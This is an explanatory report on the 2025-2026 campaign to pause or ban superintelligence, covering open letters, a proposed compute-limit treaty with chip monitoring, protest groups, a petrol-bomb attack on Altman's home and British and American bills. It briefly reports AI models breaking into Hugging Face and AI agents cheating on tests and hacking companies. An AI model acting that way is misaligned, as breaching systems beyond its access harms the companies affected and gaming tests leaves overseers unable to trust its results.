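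FLI recruited signers who agree on little else. Those from the American right included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, the retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, also signed. The list included the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, as well as the scientists Hinton, Bengio and Russell.

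The signers had different reasons for supporting the ban. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that would "groom our kids" and make money from advertisements. Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. Bengio wanted scientists to work out first how to build systems that cannot harm people. A short introduction above the statement lists several reasons, from economic obsolescence to extinction, but the statement itself gives none, so people who disagreed about the danger could still support the ban.

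The breadth of the coalition makes it hard to dismiss the demand as one party's cause. The coalition had less weight inside government, because the politicians whose names FLI publicized, including seven former members of Congress from both parties, had left office and could not vote for a ban. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the extinction statement, did not sign this one, though some of their researchers did.

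The number of signatures rose quickly at first. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, that month's newsletter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), reports that about 800 names appeared at launch and that FLI was advertising more than 15,000 by that evening. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, soon reported more than 29,000. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter gave over 50,000, and FLI's, despite its title, put the total at "almost 65,000".

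The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has web pages with different signature totals for its *Statement on Superintelligence* after October 2025. The official signing site showed 71,390 signatures in a copy saved in July 2026, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō, which ran the same petition. A list of open letters on FLI's main site, which also includes a declaration from March 2026, shows the number 134,015 directly above the statement's title. The higher figure is probably better, because the lower one is so close to the October 2025 total that it may be an old count. Even 134,015 is far fewer people than live in a single US congressional district, and the signers are spread around the world.

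### Objections to the ban as worded

FLI published two definitions of the superintelligence it wants to ban. The signing page defines it as a system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release requires only that it outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A system that beat everybody at most tasks but remained poor at a few would meet the second definition but perhaps not the first. Neither definition includes a test or specifies who would run one, and a company can hardly know in advance whether a model it has begun training will qualify.

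The policy analyst Dean Ball and others complained on X that the statement gave no details about how a moratorium would work and that one would be hard to implement. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, describe what the prohibition in the FLI statement could look like in practice. Their 2026 conference paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the statement. The statement may have given their work an audience, but it probably did not cause all of it, since parts of the paper describe the situation "as of mid-2025", before the statement existed.

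Their proposal addresses the problem of definition by regulating the computation used to train a model, which an inspector can estimate without deciding whether a machine is smarter than all humans. An agreement led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

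That limit is very low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4×10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10²⁴. People could go on using existing models, but no developer could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues argue that the limit should be cautious because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and setting it too high could be disastrous. They would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

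Supporters often describe a much narrower ban. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes that the issue "is not about AI in general". In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an opinion article for the British broadcaster LBC, he says that his group's draft bill would let other AI development for defence and competitiveness continue. Perhaps a law could do that, but the best-developed plan for enforcing a ban would stop work on general-purpose models well before anyone reached superintelligence. Some people who signed the FLI statement might not have expected that.

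#### Could anyone verify it?

Sceptics also doubt that any government could check whether a rival was obeying. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States and China have little trust in each other, and they propose to verify compliance by monitoring chips. Frontier training requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips by following sales, power consumption and tips from whistleblowers. No one would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have physical access to the rest and check whether the owners were training new models or only running old ones.

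Counting chips would not be enough, because developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that required 16 chips would need less than one after three years, and inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers. The agreement would therefore also ban some research on AI algorithms. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could enforce the ban by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

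This is a serious answer to the claim that verification is impossible, but it has major drawbacks. The paper concedes that the plan would give up beneficial capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. On the risk of abuse, it replies that a private race could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. It also concedes that a different method of building AI that needed far less computing would undermine the monitoring.

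A ban in one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. They acknowledge that the political will for their proposed agreement "does not exist today", which is partly why they would start with transparency and confidence-building measures.

#### What would count as public buy-in?

The statement does not specify how to establish public consent or whose consent is needed. A referendum, an act of parliament and a run of favourable polls could all qualify. In FLI's own poll, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence before scientists agreed on its safety. Those same people might approve as soon as scientists agreed, in which case the public condition would add nothing to the scientific one.

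Russell answered critics by playing down the ban. He called the statement "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. This reasonably describes the scientific condition, since many products are illegal to sell until the maker has shown that they are safe, and few people call that a moratorium. It does not cover the condition of public consent, which is not a safety measure. The public might refuse superintelligence for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as losing their work.

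Scher and colleagues define the scientific condition more fully than the public one. They suggest that before lifting restrictions, the world might want a field of safety research with years of success behind it, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Their plan for carrying out the letter omits its most democratic clause, public consent. An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members.

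#### Do such letters advertise AI?

Warnings that a product could overpower humanity may also be marketing, because they suggest to investors that it will be extremely powerful. This suspicion fits the extinction statement best, because executives signed it and it required nothing of them. FLI's 2025 statement is harder to read as marketing because it calls for a ban on what the companies are trying to build. Cuthbertson reports that the organisers of the follow-up declaration in March 2026 deliberately excluded industry representatives.

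The objection still partly applies to the wording. FLI's introduction to the statement repeats the companies' stated goal of building superintelligence within a decade, which spreads their forecast along with the warning. Campaigners for a ban can hardly avoid this, because a ban only makes sense if someone could build superintelligence.

### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter asked the US government to support international work on technical and governmental tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers feared that AI systems might soon take over AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control.

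Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. It had 1,134 signers on the first day, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous. The total reached 1,324 by early August, according to the software developer Willison, and later rose to 1,386.

Many senior people signed, including Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signers were a small minority of the workforce as a whole. The AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the number of launch-day signers with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the widely read AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, includes his figures.

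| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares probably understate support among researchers, because the LinkedIn totals include staff in every role. Still, nearly half of the signers came from Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing.

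The scale is new for AI employees. The Hill reported on an earlier letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked for the freedom to criticise their companies over risks. Six of them stayed anonymous, but they were accusing their employers, while the 2026 signers had their employers' approval. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", and OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). "Pacing the Frontier" is therefore better evidence of what the companies wanted from government than of workers pressuring them.

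Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign. He said in an interview that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden", but in a way that did not feel like regulatory capture or collusion among the labs (The Standard, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*).

#### How much the signers agreed on

The signers agreed less about pacing AI development than the list of names suggests. In The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google calls deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would rather have the laboratories design pacing mechanisms voluntarily before the government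 steps in. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought countries might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

Dean Ball also signed. He had criticised the 2025 statement for lacking a plan, and by July 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for it. He could support this letter without changing his mind about the 2025 statement, because the letter asks for the details he had found missing.

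Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter too soft. In its first sentence, the signatories say that a better future with AI "is not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse and begin their joint statement by praising the better commutes it would bring. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, agreed with much of the criticism but thought stronger language would have lost the letter too many signatures. He also noticed that the organisers wrote of "pacing" and avoided the older words "pause" and "slowdown".

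The other letters support his view of the trade-off. Heads of the leading companies signed the 2023 statement, which contained no demands, but not the 2025 statement, which proposed a ban. Amodei signed again in 2026, in support of a set of tools that his company might never have to use.

A deeper objection is that the tools may arrive too late. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause until the danger is plain, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous and chips keep spreading in the meantime. If they are right, governments need to set limits on AI development before they need the ability to halt it. But the agreement Scher and colleagues propose would take years to prepare, and the employees asked Washington to support much of that work, including methods for monitoring chips.

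### What followed, and what caused it

The 2025 statement has most clearly influenced other campaigners. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI backed in March, has the support of individuals and of organisations including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. According to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the declaration repeats the demand to halt superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and strong public buy-in, wording it shares with the 2025 statement.

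Effects on legislators are harder to establish. Miotti credits the 2025 letter with building momentum for an international ban. He cites a British bill to prohibit superintelligence, which Alex Sobel MP introduced with cross-party support on 8 September 2026, and an American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Both bills match the letter's central demand, so the letter may have helped make a ban seem achievable. But the British bill came almost eleven months after the letter and less than two months after the Hugging Face breach. Miotti also names a more recent opportunity, the public outcry when the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about extinction. As a campaigner for a ban, Miotti has reason to overstate the momentum.

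In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (3 September 2026), state legislators also cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies. They called the behaviour a warning shot and wrote that the reports had thrown the need for protection "into sharp relief".

"Pacing the Frontier" was connected to people in power from the start, which makes its separate effect difficult to find. The day after the launch, Altman said he had already discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI development, Axios reported. The letter and the lobbying look like parts of the same effort. In the two months before the employees' letter appeared, officials had also restricted several frontier models, and Anthropic had suspended two for weeks to comply with export controls, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI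 workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The government's national security concerns prompted those restraints.

In September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. The letter preceded both, but so did the breach, so the letter may not have prompted them. Aguirre (2026) responded coolly in *Statement*, welcoming the calls for pacing and coordination but saying that the situation required practical solutions.

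By November, some members of Congress were citing experts' warnings to argue for AI regulation, much as the letters' organisers would want. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it regulated the industry, and called for a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. She was responding to a social media post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rather than to any of the four letters.

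Team Human's *#TeamHuman* is a newer petition designed to put pressure on lawmakers from their own constituents. On its site, online video creators who claim more than 300 million subscribers between them ask their audiences to support "a global slowdown through international agreements". The form asks for a postal code so that the organisers can send each signature to the signer's own representative. A member of Congress takes a greater risk in ignoring several thousand voters from the district than in ignoring a Nobel laureate from another state. The Center for AI Safety also plans to deliver the names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

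## Campaign groups, street protest and lobbying

Unlike an open letter, which can gather signatures in a few weeks and then end, a campaign group has to keep its supporters active so that they can press again when politicians ignore them. The groups trying to slow or stop AI are small, and they disagree about whether to press the public, the companies or legislators first.

### What each group wants

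PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants a worldwide pause on the development of advanced general-purpose AI. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a 2026 review by the head of the British chapter, describes how the pause would end. An international agency would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems, and any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system. The veto is meant to reassure countries that fear missing out on the benefits by giving them bargaining power.

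The group has members in many countries and very little money. By its own account, it spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. The British chapter costs about £100,000 a year, and in spring 2026 it had no funding beyond the end of June.

PauseAI UK describes two ways it could win. In one, it becomes a lobby like the American sugar industry's, with 10,000 dedicated volunteers who meet their MPs in groups of 20. In the other, its protests keep doubling in size every seven months until an AI disaster frightens millions of people, and a march of a million forces the prime minister to open negotiations. The doubling rate is based on a few small protests, and the review calls it very rough. Even at that rate, a movement that drew 300 people in February 2026 would need almost seven years to draw a million, so the second plan depends on the disaster.

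Stop AI, a San Francisco Bay Area group, demands a permanent international ban on AI development. It uses non-violent protest, including blockades, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares its approach to that of Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group known for blocking roads.

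Stop the AI Race, led by the activist and filmmaker Michaël Trazzi, asks for less. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* reports that the group wants an international agreement that includes China to temporarily halt the training of more powerful frontier models. People could keep using existing systems, and researchers would move to narrower applications and safety work.

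Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, founded Pull the Plug in Britain around the turn of 2026. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, an October 2026 report, says that the group has about 300 members, most aged 20 to 40, and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. The group disrupts industry events. That autumn, a 28-year-old bartender filmed two companions unfurling a banner at a London dinner with a senior Nvidia executive, and the group posted the clip on Instagram.

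ControlAI focuses mainly on legislators. Its staff brief them individually about the risk of extinction from superintelligence, then ask them to take a public position. ControlAI's backers include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) started a campaign called Protect What's Human in February 2026.

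PauseAI and ControlAI have different explanations for why legislators have done so little. ControlAI says that most legislators have never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks. PauseAI thinks legislators can agree with the argument and still do nothing because no voters are asking them to act. By PauseAI's account, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position at its Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. Both explanations can be true, since legislators need to know about the risks and also have a reason to act on them.

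Formosa Deportiva reports that technology insiders fund several of the campaigns. Their money doesn't make the supporters less sincere, but it is poor evidence of how many citizens care, and turnout is better evidence.

### How many people turned up

PauseAI's early protests were small. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* announced protests in seven places across six countries for October 2023. ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) reported that about 20 people stood outside the British government's science department in May 2024. A London protest in the summer of 2025 attracted a few dozen.

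The march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on 28 February 2026 was far larger. Transformer gives a peak estimate of 300 people, and PauseAI (2026) claimed more than 300 in its press release. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards.

Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026) reported plans for a march on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco on 21 March. Reports differ on the size of the July march there. Hindustan Times, drawing on the San Francisco Chronicle, put it at over 200, while the German site rf-news, in *San Francisco*, counted about 350 and called it the largest demonstration against AI development in American history. If that claim is right, the March event must have been smaller. Yeni Şafak reported "hundreds" at PauseAI UK's London march in November.

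| Date | Place | Demand | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | London | Pause the development of large models | About 20 (ReadWrite) |
| Autumn 2025 | San Francisco, outside Anthropic | Stop AI's permanent ban | One hunger striker (Gazetteer SF) |
| February 2026 | London | Company heads should publicly back a pause | 300 at peak (Transformer); over 300 (PauseAI); 500 over the day (Pull the Plug) |
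| March 2026 | San Francisco | March on three AI companies | Fewer than in July, if rf-news is right |
| July 2026 | San Francisco | International halt to training more powerful models | Over 200 (Hindustan Times); about 350 (rf-news) |
| November 2026 | London | Pause and tighter regulation | Hundreds (Yeni Şafak) |

Attendance grew from 20 people to 300 in under two years, though London regularly sees marches many times that size for other causes. If attendance had kept doubling every seven months, the November march would have drawn about 730 people. "Hundreds" could mean that many or half as many, so it is unclear whether the trend held.

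Gazetteer SF reports that Stop AI's protests, including the hunger strike outside Anthropic, won scattered media attention, but that the group has still struggled to gain traction in San Francisco.

Recruitment has risen faster than attendance. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, according to Formosa Deportiva. They reached 681 in the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning about extinction. Around that time, Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, handed out leaflets at a Tube station in Brixton and called it "the easiest flyering we've ever done".

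This is roughly what PauseAI UK predicted. According to its review, AI progress itself would largely persuade the public, and the group's job was to organise people who were already worried. But that prediction also implies a smaller causal role for the movement than its leaders might like, since the companies' accidents and an employee's resignation brought people in, and PauseAI gave them something to do.

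### Extinction risk and present harms

Most opponents of AI belong to one of two camps. Safety campaigners fear that future systems could escape human control and kill everyone. Ethics campaigners object to harms that AI is already causing or soon will, such as lost work, surveillance and pollution. Each camp has a reason to resent the other, because talk of extinction can draw attention away from people who are suffering now, and a copyright law does nothing to keep future systems under human control.

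Both camps marched in London in February 2026. Transformer's reporter met a computer science graduate who feared human extinction but doubted that current models were anywhere near capable of causing it. A picture-book illustrator had spent six hours sewing a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". Many marchers brought up data centres and their water use. At an OpenAI protest described in Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, a man named Girling worried about autonomous weapons and rich people who answer to nobody.

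Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, told the London crowd that they disagreed about many things but had all concluded that AI should slow down. The organisers did not try to settle those disagreements, and speakers from different causes took turns outside each company's office. One of them, the academic Rachael Kent, had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices and hardly mentioned AI. According to PauseAI UK's review, PauseAI and Pull the Plug were represented in equal numbers. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* also lists Mad Youth Organise, which campaigns against corporations "getting rich while we get sick".

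PauseAI presents the two sets of concerns as points on one scale, along which society moves as AI gets more powerful. It hopes that people who join because of job losses or killer robots will later come to worry about extinction. Unpublished research by Social Change Lab, which Transformer saw, gives this some support. Of the issues it examined, autonomous weapons were the most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

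PauseAI and Stop AI took part in a similar march in San Francisco in July, alongside Stop the AI Race, QuitGPT, AI Action and Evitable. Many marchers told reporters about layoffs at local technology companies.

"Slow down" works well as a slogan for a march, but a bill has to specify what must slow down. A pause on training larger models would do nothing for an illustrator whose pictures a company has already used. One musician at the London march wanted a licensing scheme that allowed only legitimate uses of AI, which would not obviously prevent a laboratory from training a dangerous model in private. Campaigners for a pause and campaigners for artists' rights can back each other's bills, but so far their joint events have expressed a common mood without producing an agreed text. PauseAI UK is wary of going further. In its review, the group warns of strong incentives to water down its message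 and welcomes having a name that commits it to a pause.

### Citizens' assemblies

Pull the Plug's main demand, a citizens' assembly, avoids this disagreement by leaving the decision to others. An assembly is a panel of randomly selected people who hear evidence from several sides, discuss it and recommend a policy. Campaigners who want opposite things from AI can all support holding one. An assembly could also establish the "strong public buy-in" that FLI's superintelligence statement requires. Members who had spent several weekends on the subject would give more considered answers than people responding to a phone poll.

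Transformer doubts that calls for citizens' assemblies on AI will succeed. Campaigners on climate and the economy have often asked for such assemblies and rarely made much progress, and neither Britain nor the United States has even basic AI regulation yet.

The word "binding" makes the demand much harder to meet. Parliament would have to pass a law handing over some of its power, and a majority willing to do that could instead regulate AI directly. A British assembly would have no authority over a laboratory in California. Safety campaigners also might not like the verdict, since an assembly could decide that faster medical research is worth the risk.

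### The OpenAI blockade

Stop AI's best-known action led to the first jail sentence. On 22 February 2025, its members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting on the pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move. In June 2026 a jury convicted one of them, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespassing and three other misdemeanours, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026).

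Kaufmyn argued necessity, a defence for people who break the law to prevent a greater harm. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley AI researcher who signed the pause letter, testified for her. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* reports that the jury rejected the argument. Necessity usually requires an imminent danger and no lawful alternative, and the police had offered her one on the spot. The judge dismissed the charge of interfering with a business on free speech grounds and sentenced her to 14 days, of which she expected to serve seven. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's offices.

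She went to jail on 14 August, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, said she could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Only about 20 people had come to hear the sentence announced outside City Hall. By then Stop AI was turning from company executives such as Sam Altman to San Francisco's elected supervisors, who are easier to reach but cannot enact an international ban. Kaufmyn's reason was that "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

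### Violence and the radical flank

At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco. Security staff put out the fire and nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he was allegedly threatening to burn down. He faces charges that include attempted murder and arson. Investigators found a plan to kill Altman and a list of other senior AI figures with their personal details, according to Israel National News' *Assassination attempt targets Jewish OpenAI CEO*. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, and new details of his mental health emerged in court, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

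Moreno-Gama had a loose connection to PauseAI. The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he wrote essays about human extinction and posted on PauseAI's Discord server as "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against machines in the *Dune* novels. In December 2025 he wrote there that it was "time to actually act". A moderator warned him that calling for violence would get anyone banned, and PauseAI later removed him from the server. Posting in a group's chat is a much weaker tie than working for it, and the moderator's warning suggests that PauseAI was enforcing its rule against violence before the attack.

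Stop AI condemned the Molotov cocktail attack on the home of OpenAI's CEO and said that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody ever associated with the group had been involved. In November 2025, a former associate of the group had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", and OpenAI had locked down its headquarters, according to Common Dreams' *Suspect Arrested After Molotov Cocktail Thrown at Home of OpenAI CEO* (2026).

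Other attackers had no reported link to the campaign groups. Formosa Deportiva reports that someone fired shots into an Indianapolis politician's home over plans for data centres, and that vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. It quotes Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at Leiden University and expects anti-AI violence to become more prominent if governments do not meet demands for accountability and democracy.

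Scholars of social movements call the effect of extremists on their moderate allies the radical flank effect. It can be positive, when officials become more willing to deal with moderates who look reasonable by comparison, or negative, when the public blames the whole movement for what its extremists do. Studies of earlier movements have found both, so the theory alone is not enough to predict what will happen with AI.

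Fournes expects the negative effect even from non-violent direct action. He called such tactics "extremely counterproductive" and said they would give AI companies "a golden opportunity" to describe campaigners as criminals. PauseAI's leaders took a similar view in 2024, when they ruled out sit-ins for the time being and one of them hoped to make the group a "moderate base" for others. Pull the Plug has drawn attention. In September 2026 one of its members climbed on a chair at a London conference and denounced the industry. The video received 153,000 likes on Instagram and a mention in the Washington Post, though likes don't measure public sympathy, which is Fournes's concern.

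There is little sign so far that the radicals have had a large effect in either direction. In Navigator Research's polling, support for more regulation rose over a period that included the attack on Altman's house. The attack evidently did not turn the public against regulation, though the summer's AI incidents could have masked some loss of support. PauseAI's sign-ups jumped after news about AI systems, so there is no obvious reason to credit the radicals for the increase.

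The moderates also keep less distance from the radicals than the theory assumes. PauseAI rejects direct action, yet it marched with Pull the Plug in London and with Stop AI in San Francisco, and a bystander would probably not know which group had blocked which company's doors. Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was working on a way to monitor anti-AI activism.

### What ControlAI obtained in Westminster

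ControlAI's British campaign has the most measurable results of any of these groups. The group began approaching parliamentarians in late 2024 with no existing contacts, and about three of its 9 to 15 employees worked on the campaign. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* by 5 May 2026. The signers agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they want the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised for the most powerful systems. Nearly half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign before meeting ControlAI signed.

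Ninety-three of the 125 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the other 32 sat in devolved legislatures. The 125 therefore included about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%.

The assessment ranks ControlAI's campaign among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics. Members of Torchbearer Community wrote it and declare a conflict of interest, because their group collaborates with ControlAI and some ControlAI staff helped found it. Their comparison with eight other campaigns also shows that the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the EU, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, nearly twice as many as ControlAI did in 16 months. ControlAI looks faster only because its total includes peers and members of devolved legislatures. But it had a much less familiar subject and no sympathetic press.

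In the Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion. The Climate Change Act became law three and a half years after the campaign's launch. ControlAI has mobilised far fewer people. Its British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails to politicians, and the assessment credits those emails with only five to ten signatures. ControlAI gives them more credit on its website, where it says lawmakers support the campaign partly because of "thousands of messages from people like you". If the lower estimate is right, the campaign mostly shows that well-briefed staff can persuade politicians in private. That fits Suleyman's theory about citizens less well than the theory that experts drive restraint.

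But one law does not prove that mass pressure is necessary, particularly when the campaigns chosen for the assessment were well known and relatively successful. Greenpeace had volunteers knock on 50,000 doors and collected 223,737 pledges from voters, yet candidates received only about 10,000 emails.

Backbenchers are also easier to meet than ministers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, British ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the technology, and roughly one with ControlAI. The science department held almost nine meetings with industry for every one with anybody else. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, so these figures do not prove undue influence, but they show that ControlAI was mostly talking to people who could not change government policy themselves.

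#### Debates, an amendment and a bill

The signatures led to some parliamentary activity. The Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, won the backing of 11 colleagues from three parties for his proposed amendment to a cybersecurity bill. It would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The government has since rejected such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

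On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence outright. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that ControlAI drafted it. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system able to seriously harm Britain's security because it can displace, subvert or get around the human authorities. Defining it by the damage it could do avoids a weakness of FLI's definitions, which require comparing a machine's intelligence with a person's. But regulators would have to judge what a system could do before anyone had seen it happen. The bill would therefore also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to building such a system.

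Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's coming presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Fewer signed the letter than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the statement. Some may not have seen the letter in time, but it also supported a ban, whereas the statement had asked for regulation in general terms.

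The government refused to support Sobel's bill. He had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law, and such bills rarely pass without the government's help. The bill's second reading was set for 13 November, but lawyers writing for Mondaq thought it unlikely to get much further.

At the end of November, Burnham adopted part of the letter's agenda. Speaking to a committee of MPs, he put AI safety at the top of Britain's G20 agenda and called for countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he wants developers to be open about risks and report incidents, and independent experts to check their work. He did not propose a ban. Downing Street attributes his concern to briefings from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models,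 and to conversations with the heads of laboratories. ControlAI may also have helped, since it had briefed the prime minister's office under his predecessor and had campaigned for this use of the G20, but Downing Street's account does not credit it.

#### Outside Britain

ControlAI has repeated the method elsewhere with fewer people. One employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices with the equivalent of slightly more than one full-time employee. Miotti writes that it also shared a draft ban with congressional offices from both parties.

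In late September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence, and both were in committee in November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. ControlAI's lobbying may have built support for such bills, but someone else appears to have written them. Casar's bill would also pause all training above a set amount of computing power until a new federal department was ready to regulate it, whereas ControlAI presents its own draft as an alternative to slowing AI in general.

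## Elections and campaign money in 2026

Legislators can usually ignore a briefing or an open letter without consequence, but they can lose their seats in an election. In November 2026, American voters elected the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. AI executives and investors had spent the preceding year trying to influence the results.

### How votes and money put pressure on legislators

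Voters can replace an opponent of AI regulation with a supporter, or they can make a sitting politician change position for fear of losing. Politicians can feel this pressure even when few seats change hands, provided they believe that some voters would switch over the issue. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, once said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". Facing re-election and a growing backlash, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres.

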